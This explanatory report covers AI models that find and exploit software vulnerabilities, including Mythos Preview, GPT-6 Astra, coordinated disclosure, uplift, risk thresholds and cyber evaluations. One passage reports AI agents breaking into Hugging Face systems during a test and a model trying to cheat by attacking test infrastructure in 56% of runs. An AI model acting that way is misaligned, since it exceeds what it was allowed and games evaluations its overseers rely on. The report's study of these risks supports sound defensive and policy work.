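# AI models that find software vulnerabilities other models miss: the added risk and how access is restricted

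## What is meant by a model that finds flaws other models miss?

Nearly every large program contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids, such as revealing private files or shutting down. For decades people looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automated tests. They now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. During 2026 the strongest of these models found so many serious vulnerabilities that their developers began to limit who could use the models.

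The best-known of these models is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic released it only to chosen partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had by then found high-severity vulnerabilities by the thousand, and all the leading operating systems and web browsers had some. Most had no fix yet, so Anthropic kept their details secret. Outsiders can follow one of these flaws from start to finish. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being very hard to break into.

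### The life of a vulnerability

In 1998, OpenBSD's developers added a feature to make network connections more efficient, but it contained a mistake that let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Nobody seems to have noticed for 27 years, until Mythos Preview found the flaw. Anthropic told the developers privately, and they published a patch to fix it on March 25, 2026. The patch is three lines long, according to Plura in *OpenBSD 7.9*. The notice from OpenBSD (2026) is one sentence long and mentions only that certain network packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the system. Anthropic disclosed the flaw publicly thirteen days after the patch.

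Security researchers call this order of events coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells a software maker about a flaw privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that handles such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The finder reports the flaw, the maker checks the report and writes the patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. The process can fail early because many organisations still give outside researchers no clear way to report a flaw, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

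| Stage | Who knows of the flaw | The OpenBSD case | Opening for an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | Nobody | 1998 | None until somebody finds it |
| Discovery | The finder | Early 2026 | Complete, if the finder is the attacker |
| Private report and repair | Finder and maker | Until March 25, 2026 | Open to anyone who finds the same flaw separately |
| Patch and publication | Everyone | March 25 and April 7, 2026 | The patch shows where the flaw was |
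| Installation | Everyone | Each owner's own date | Every machine still without the patch |

A vulnerability is a zero-day until the software's maker learns of it, and until then no fix exists. Attackers do exploit vulnerabilities this early. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. A few flaws that spies had secretly used for months could pull the mean down that far. A count by the firm VulnCheck is easier to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that almost 30% of the vulnerabilities first seen under attack in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they received a public identifier, up from 24%. The other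 70% or so were attacked only afterwards. Not all of the vulnerabilities attacked early were zero-days, since some makers had published a warning before the identifier existed.

The late window is long because organisations are slow to install fixes. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. The organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) adds that 31% of all breaches now begin with a vulnerability, and that vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen passwords for the first time. These figures describe 2025, before Mythos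 Preview existed, and Kutscher did not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches.

A model can help an attacker without finding any new flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account by Anthropic's own staff, describes giving the model a list of 100 known and repaired flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote a working attack program for more than half of them. One of the harder programs took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that delay helped protect people who patch late.

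### Finding, exploiting, attacking

An exploit is a working program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for it and using that exploit against a real organisation are three separate skills, though press coverage tends to call them all "hacking".

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. In early 2026, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, examine nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high-severity. Across open-source projects, the same model found more than 500 unknown flaws, a total that includes 112 reports sent to Mozilla, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the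 Firefox flaws. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and both exploits worked only in a test setup where the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. This is a very large improvement in writing exploits, but it doesn't show how much the ability to find flaws had changed.

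Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent research group's review of the public evidence, broadly concludes that Mythos Preview is clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its improvement in finding vulnerabilities is uncertain. Even so, the model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, and after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit.

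The two skills do reinforce each other, though. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that can write one raises fewer false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview's reports have a good reputation. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, that someone reading the code might have dismissed as harmless because a standard defence should have blocked it. Only the attempt to write an exploit revealed that the defence did not apply there.

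To carry out an attack, an attacker has to get into a network, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable, usually while people are trying to stop them. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on these multi-step simulations. But the simulated networks were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable", a limit that The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* stresses. A bank with a security team on duty would be harder to attack.

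### The same request from either side

Finding vulnerabilities is a standard case of dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve both protection and harm. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to repair the code or from someone who has copied it and means to break in. The wording doesn't reveal what the person will do with the answer. Anthropic's own researchers used almost the same words when they, in effect, asked Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability in a program.

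Drawing the line at exploits instead would not give a clean rule. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that defenders need reliable discovery, sorting and patching far more often than they need a finished exploit, which seems right for most daily work. But in the FreeBSD case, defenders learned how serious the flaw was from the exploit. Developers also can't easily train a model to find and patch flaws without making it better at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not set out to teach Mythos Preview these skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and that the same improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting.

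Older tools also helped both attackers and defenders. Fuzzers, for example, are programs that feed software huge amounts of random input and check for crashes. When researchers first ran them at large scale, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers are now also a routine part of defence. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same pattern and eventually help defenders more than attackers, after a difficult period.

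### Compared with what?

The added risk from a model depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. The same model can offer large uplift one year and almost none the next if better tools become available.

The obvious comparison is with widely available models, which anyone can use without special approval. A restricted model is a model, or a less guarded version of a model, that only approved users can access. Widely available models include open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) can be downloaded and run outside the developer's control. Leaving open-weight models out of the comparison would make a restricted model look more dangerous than it is, because attackers can already use them to find flaws without a company closing their accounts or blocking their requests. OpenAI wrote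 in February 2026 that many models with strong security skills would soon be broadly available, including open-weight ones.

A model should also be compared with existing tools such as fuzzers, which are inexpensive, can run continuously, and are good at finding flaws that make a program crash. Fuzzers are much weaker when a program does something forbidden without any visible fault, such as letting a user skip the password. They can also miss crashes that need a very particular input. Anthropic reports a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. A good model is therefore a real improvement on a fuzzer for at least some kinds of flaw.

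Hired experts are the hardest part of the baseline to pin down. A government with its own team of specialists could find and exploit vulnerabilities long before 2026, so for such a team a model mostly saves time. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview write exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. A model can also let beginners do work they could not do before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious vulnerability and had a complete working exploit the next morning. An estimate of uplift therefore means little unless it specifies who is using the model.

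### Who had missed the OpenBSD flaw?

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD uncovered a 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. It took about a thousand runs of the model and cost under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

People had certainly missed the flaw, even though generations of security-minded programmers had worked on the system. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, checked the project's change history from outside and confirmed that the code around the fix dates from about 27 years ago. Random testing would have needed a very unlikely input to trigger the crash. Plura doubts that anyone ever used the flaw in a real attack.

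Anthropic's account of the OpenBSD search doesn't show whether other models would have missed the flaw, because it includes no matching thousand runs with an older model. Fort founded AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding flaws, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, as Anthropic does. Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the relevant piece of OpenBSD code. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem in a single reply, and another worked out most of it. Several missed it, and one described the code as sound.

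This tested whether the models could recognise a flaw, and Fort says plainly that they did not search a whole codebase on their own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models had also received hints about what to look for. False alarms are a further problem, because a model that flags safe code along with flawed code has not found much. When Fort showed six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, only GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe in all three tries.

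Later attempts came closer to a real search. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models working through entire codebases repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, but it lists only unconfirmed candidates for OpenBSD. In August 2026, *Finding zero days with any model*, published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, described a researcher who replicated the showcase findings with Opus 4.6, other commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Those findings had been public for four months by then, and it is easier to build a search when one knows there is something to find. The researcher also reported new zero-days, to which that objection does not apply.

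Perhaps the better evidence comes from code that other AI tools had already searched, and it is mixed. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. In Firefox, two months after Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped to identify 271 more, but nobody has shown that the two searches involved equal effort. A strict test of "finds what others miss" would give each model the same code, supporting software and budget, and would count false alarms as well as real vulnerabilities. Epoch AI could not settle the question for Mythos Preview because Project Glasswing brought a surge in spending along with the new model.

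### Main events, February to October 2026

- **February 5:** OpenAI begins Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users security help that it blocks for others.
- **March 6:** Mozilla announces fixes for the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found.
- **March 25:** OpenBSD publishes its patch for the 27-year-old flaw.
- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners.
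- **April 21:** Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with helping to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in security tests.
- **August 11:** APNIC's blog carries the replication with commercial and open-weight models.
- **October 6:** Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access and moves Glasswing members into it.

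## Why is this ability treated as a separate level of risk?

People can misuse AI models in many ways, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both singled out the ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities, and each has held back a model because of it. Neither company sets its reasoning out in quite this form, but it is roughly as follows:

1. Few people can find serious vulnerabilities, so many flaws stay hidden.
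2. A strong enough model removes that limit, because anyone who can pay for it can run thousands of searches.
3. An attacker needs one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to fix them all.
4. Fixes take weeks or months to reach everyone who runs the software.
5. If only one model can find certain flaws, its developer can therefore reduce the danger by withholding it while defenders catch up.

### Were skilled people the limit?

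When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it explained that many flaws go unnoticed for years because only a few experts have the skill to find and exploit them. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw fits that explanation, but it could also have survived because nobody spent long enough on that part of the code, even though plenty of people could have found it. If so, cheap models that anyone can run will also be able to put in the time, and withholding the best model protects less. The later replications with open-weight models offer some support for this.

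It is also doubtful that most attackers were short of flaws to exploit. Most of the vulnerabilities attacked in 2025 were already public, and many organisations patch slowly, so gangs that target the slowest organisations already have more flaws than they can use.

An attacker who wants to get into a well-run bank or a military network is more likely to need new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, says that novel attacks, such as those using new zero-days, "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce". So the shortage of skill probably did hold back attacks on careful targets, which are also the attacks that could do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers set up, advises companies to look for this sort of bottleneck, where help from AI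 would make a real difference to an attacker.

### How much of the limit does a model remove?

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found nearly all of its vulnerabilities without human steering. Models had already been improving quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players break into deliberately flawed systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI attributed the general improvement partly to models working on their own for longer, which makes it practical to attack through repeated attempts. However, finding a real zero-day is stronger evidence of this skill than a high contest score, because contest problems have known answers.

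Some skilled work remains, because someone has to separate real flaws from false alarms, which Mythos Preview still raised in curl. This work falls more heavily on defenders. An attacker can have the model try to write an exploit for every candidate flaw and ignore the candidates where it fails. Defenders can run the same test, but a failed exploit doesn't prove that the code is safe, so they still have to review those candidates.

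### One flaw against all of them

An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so a defender has to fix them all. Suppose a bank's software has 60 flaws that attackers could find, and the bank has a 90% chance of having fixed each one, independently of the others. The chance that it has fixed all 60 is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, so an attacker almost certainly has a way in.

But many attacks need several flaws in a row. To take over a computer through its web browser, an attacker may have to exploit the browser itself, then escape its sandbox (the sealed-off area where it runs web pages), then gain administrator rights. Suppose the same 60 flaws are useful only as 20 separate chains of three. Each chain works only if the bank has missed all three flaws, and the probability of that is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the 20 chains works is about 2%.

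The figure for real networks probably lies between 2% and near certainty, since one flaw can be part of many chains and an organisation that is slow to patch one program is usually slow to patch others. The saying is therefore true of poorly protected systems and exaggerated for well-protected ones. A model that can chain flaws weakens layered defences. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. But a defender can break such a chain by fixing any one of the flaws in it.

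### What withholding can and cannot do

The best-supported step in the argument is that patching is slow. This is a reason to give defenders a head start, not to keep a model secret indefinitely. Withholding the model leaves the flaws in the software, and Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long. Withholding therefore helps only to the extent that defenders use the time to fix flaws before someone else finds them.

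It also depends on nobody stealing the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the equivalent of OpenAI's rules, recommends guarding a model with dangerous cyber abilities mainly against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but considers stronger security probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and changes in people's behaviour would limit the damage. That may be reasonable, but a developer that hopes to keep an ability away from hostile governments would need stronger security.

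Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop it from attacking systems by itself while its developer trains or tests it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its model Astra, treats this as a separate route to severe harm, alongside malicious users. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier security test. OpenAI then built a test with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs. Astra, which is better at writing exploits, never tried. The more skilled model was safer on this one test, so a developer has to measure how a model behaves separately from what it can do.

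### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a widely used program contains 100 vulnerabilities. A public model finds 30 of them, and a restricted model finds the same 30 plus 40 more. Releasing the restricted model would let attackers find 70, but they could already find 30 with the public model, so the uplift from the release is 40. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists, which here comes from those 40 vulnerabilities.

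The uplift is smaller for an attacker whose human experts would find some of the extra flaws themselves. Suppose the experts would find 20 flaws without any model: 10 that the public model finds, eight of the restricted model's extra 40, and two that neither model finds. Only the eight reduce the uplift, from 40 to 32. In general, if R, P and H are the sets of flaws that the restricted model, the public model and the human experts find, the uplift is the number of flaws in R that are in neither P nor H.

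| Attacker's position | Usable flaws that the release adds |
| --- | --- |
| Has only the public model | 40 |
| Also has experts who would find 8 of the 40 | 32 |
| Has a government team that would find 25 of the 40 | 15 |
| Has only the public model, after defenders have fixed 30 of the 40 everywhere | 10 |

Project Glasswing aims for what the last row describes, because fixing flaws lowers the uplift permanently, while withholding the model lowers it only temporarily.

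Counting flaws can understate uplift. The restricted model might write working exploits for the 30 flaws that the public model can find but not exploit, and Mythos Preview's results on Firefox suggest that this could matter more than finding the extra 40. The count also leaves out the time an attacker gains when a model finds in an afternoon what a team would have found in a year. On the other hand, it treats all flaws as equal, when many of the 40 might only crash the program and one might let an attacker read every customer's records.

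### How developers and the EU draw the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, called High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (well-protected ones) or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

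A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets and carry them out when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Broadly, OpenAI classes abilities as High if they make existing dangers considerably worse, and as Critical if they create a new kind of danger. Governments have found and used zero-days for years, but OpenAI worries that a Critical model could let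 someone acting alone hack military or industrial systems and cause a catastrophe.

The boundary between the High and Critical levels is imprecise. OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience* that High covers models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A model that does this occasionally is High, and one that does it across "many" critical systems without help is Critical, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so someone has to judge which level applies.

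OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level, but only until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security rules, which was narrower than a full halt.

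Google has a single risk level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures this uplift by comparison with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 it introduced lower warning levels for some dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic is the exception, because its main policy on catastrophic risk has no cybersecurity threshold. The July 2026 version of this policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage, and one for the automation of research. The version that took effect on April 2 had no cybersecurity threshold either. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview, so its best-known decision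 to restrict a model did not come from a threshold in this policy. Anthropic may have defined a cyber level elsewhere, since it handles some legal requirements, such as those of California's AI safety law SB 53, in separate documents.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code makes cyber offence one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models. Its definition covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier or much more damaging, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities or the writing of exploits. The code sets no common threshold for an acceptable model, so each company must set and justify its own criteria.

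### What a model can do, or what it adds

A risk threshold can be absolute, based on what a model can do, or relative, based on what it adds to the tools people already have. OpenAI's Critical level is absolute, because a model that meets it will still meet it after competitors catch up. Google's level works as an absolute one even though "uplift" is a relative term, because Google measures it against a fixed baseline without generative AI. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline (its example is tools from 2021) when it decides whether a type of danger is new enough to track.

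The two kinds of threshold can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that in the invented example a rival company releases an open-weight model that finds 68 of the restricted model's 70 flaws. The restricted model is as capable as before, so its risk is unchanged under an absolute threshold. Under a relative threshold its risk is now much lower, because releasing it would add only two flaws, instead of 40, to those that people can already find with other models.

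Developers have written rules for roughly this situation:

- Google would still count its model as having reached the cyber level. When it decides about release, though, it takes other public models into account, and if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards it considers the added risk probably low.
- OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but it must first confirm rigorously that the rival model exists and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.
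- Anthropic may argue from marginal risk too. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say so when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic gave up this commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it at the same time, each citing the others.

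The EU code limits this kind of reasoning. A company may skip some steps, such as outside testing, if its model is no more dangerous than a reference model. But the reference model's own risk must be acceptable, which rules out a rival's reckless release, and the company must know enough about the reference model to judge.

Relative thresholds can also miss small steps that add up. Suppose eight developers release models one after another, each finding five more of the 100 flaws than the last, so that public models go from finding 30 to 70. A rule triggered only by large additions would never apply, even though the eight releases together add the same 40 flaws as the single release that seemed dangerous. Fixed baselines avoid this problem.

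Absolute thresholds can also miss risks. A model might find serious flaws in one brand of hospital pump that no other tool can find, but be mediocre at everything else. It would fall well short of "many" critical systems, yet releasing it could add a lot of risk for hospitals that use the pump. Absolute thresholds can also stay in force after they have stopped being useful. Once the open-weight rival exists, restricting the other model mostly inconveniences honest users. It therefore seems sensible to use an absolute threshold to decide which models need close study, and a relative comparison to decide how far to restrict them. Google's rules come close to this.

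### Security tools have always been dual use

One objection to treating this ability as a separate level of risk is that fuzzers also helped both attackers and defenders, and nobody restricted them. If every better tool had needed special approval, defenders would have worse tools today.

The companies don't deny that their models are dual use, but they argue that the models require less skill than older tools. A fuzzer gives its user a crash, which takes skill to turn into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview gave even untrained engineers a finished exploit. The model therefore helps people who couldn't have built an attack with the older tools, and these are the people who got the highest uplift in the example.

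The history of fuzzers is still a good argument against restricting a model forever. A powerful new tool uncovers a backlog of old flaws, and once software makers have fixed those and begun using the tool on new code, attackers find less with it. It is uncertain how quickly this will happen with language models, because each stronger model may uncover its own backlog. The argument is also weaker when a developer restricts particular uses instead of a whole model, as OpenAI planned to do by releasing Astra to the public and limiting only its most advanced security work.

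### Defenders gain at least as much

The other objection is that a model that finds flaws is at least as useful to the people who fix them as to attackers. In the example, releasing the model gives the program's makers the same 40 flaws it gives attackers, and fixing a flaw protects every user, while attackers have to break into targets one at a time. Anthropic largely agrees and expects such models to help people write new software with far fewer flaws. Mozilla's Firefox fixes are an early sign of the benefit.

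Defenders, however, need more time than attackers to use the same discovery. Suppose, again with invented dates, that both get a model on day 0 and find the same flaw on day 5. The attackers have an exploit on day 6. The software's maker publishes a patch on day 20, and if the median organisation takes 43 days to install it, as in Verizon's figures, that organisation is exposed until day 63. That is 57 days of exposure, even though both sides found the flaw on the same day.

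If the defenders get the model 60 days earlier, the maker publishes the patch 40 days before the attackers get the model. Half of all organisations have installed it by day 3, two days before the attackers would have found the flaw, but the other half remain open to attack. The early patch also puts those organisations in some danger sooner, because attackers can study it with the public model and work out what it repairs.

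So the case for withholding a model depends on attackers benefiting from it sooner than defenders, even if they would not benefit more overall, and on the defenders who matter having early access. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program does not benefit from a head start that only large companies receive. If the volunteer would have used the model to find and fix the flaws quickly, and attackers were likely to find them anyway, withholding the model from the volunteer has made that program's users less safe.

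## How can a developer tell that a model has this ability?

A developer can tell that a model is able to exploit previously unknown flaws once it has written a working exploit for one. Showing that a model lacks this ability is much harder, because a model that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or different instructions. This explains why OpenAI rated Astra in two steps. By August 7, 2026, a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments were enough for OpenAI to say it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI needed until September 1 to gather enough evidence that Astra had reached that level, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

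Tests of this ability have changed quickly. According to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, researchers first used multiple-choice questions and then problems from hacking contests, which were harder but often unrealistic. Developers now rely mainly on benchmarks of known flaws, searches for unknown flaws in real software, assessments led by human experts, and cyber ranges.

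### Benchmarks made of known flaws

The easiest way to test a model is on vulnerabilities that people have already found and fixed, because the tester knows the right answer. CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, contains about 1,500 such flaws from open-source projects. The model gets a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. A computer can check this. But the description indicates roughly what is wrong, so a good score shows that the model can reproduce a flaw, not necessarily that it could have found it.

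ExploitBench tests a later step, turning a known vulnerability into an exploit. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that contamination, the presence of answers in a model's training data, might have raised the score. After a software maker fixes a serious flaw, researchers often publish detailed explanations and sometimes complete exploits. A model trained on them can get a perfect score partly from memory.

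OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent high-severity flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Astra's score fell to 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 12%. Sol also used nearly 140,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), while Astra used about 75,000, so Astra succeeded roughly six times as often per token.

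The new flaws may be harder than the old ones, because Chrome's developers keep adding defences, so the fall from 100% to 39% doesn't mean that Astra had memorised 61% of the answers. Astra's lead over Sol is better evidence of its ability, because both models faced the same 20 flaws, but 20 is a small sample. If Astra had one attempt at each flaw, 39% would be about eight successes, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

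Perhaps the most important result is that Astra, while working on the 20 flaws, also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, which the benchmark did not require. Because nobody had reported these two flaws, Astra could hardly have memorised them. OpenAI got these results with the settings it gives to approved security users, so they don't describe what an ordinary user of Astra can do.

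### Searching real software for unknown flaws

Some tests are designed to have a model look for zero-days. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared way in, and a security goal that the testers can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 on the same version of the test.

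| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular's difficulty ratings therefore don't reliably predict which challenges are harder for a model, and the totals are more informative than the breakdown by difficulty.

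A model can solve some of the challenges by exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic setup, so the 86 solved challenges do not represent 86 zero-days. Irregular says only that Astra found "multiple" zero-days that Sol missed, and describes three. One, in a widely used database, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. The third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for the test, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

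Searches like these can't show how many flaws a model missed, because nobody knows how many the software contains. Testers can still compare two models on the same software. People also have to confirm each finding, which limits how many targets a developer can test.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

While a developer keeps a zero-day's details private, outsiders have only its word that the flaw is real. A cryptographic hash can partly solve this problem. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. A developer can use it as follows:

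1. It writes a full report on the flaw and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It publishes the file's hash, so that everyone can see the date.
3. The software's maker repairs the flaw.
4. The developer publishes the file, and anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one from step 2.

If the two hashes match, the developer had exactly this report on the earlier date. To fake a match, the developer would have needed two different reports with the same hash, and finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the report's contents. Without it, if a developer hashed only the name of the Firefox source file that contains a flaw, anyone could hash the names of all Firefox's source files and see which one matched.

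The hash proves nothing until the developer publishes the report, since anyone can post 64 characters. Even then, it doesn't prove that a model, rather than a person, found the flaw. A developer could also post 1,000 hashes and later release reports for only the 50 whose flaws turned out to be real, so readers would need to know what happened to the other 950.

### Experts, and the decision on Astra

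In an expert-led assessment, security specialists direct the test, usually on a difficult target, and judge whether the result would work in a real attack. Astra's targets included a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, neither of which OpenAI named. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

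This is the strongest part of OpenAI's evidence, because Astra found new flaws and turned them into complete attacks on well-defended products. It is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention how many other targets the experts tried, how much they helped the model, or how GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same two products.

One of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but a browser and an operating system are only two. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the two tests may have used different products. Still, OpenAI had to use judgement to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level, because no score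 could determine it.

OpenAI made that judgement itself. According to the company, its framework has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI had some reason to avoid a Critical rating, which obliged it to add safeguards and contributed to delays. It also had some reason to want one, because the rating advertises how capable the model is. Tests by outsiders are useful because they don't depend on which incentive was stronger.

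### The Zero Energy range

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The range that Mythos Preview completed in April contained a weak route that the designers had left for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to discover its own.

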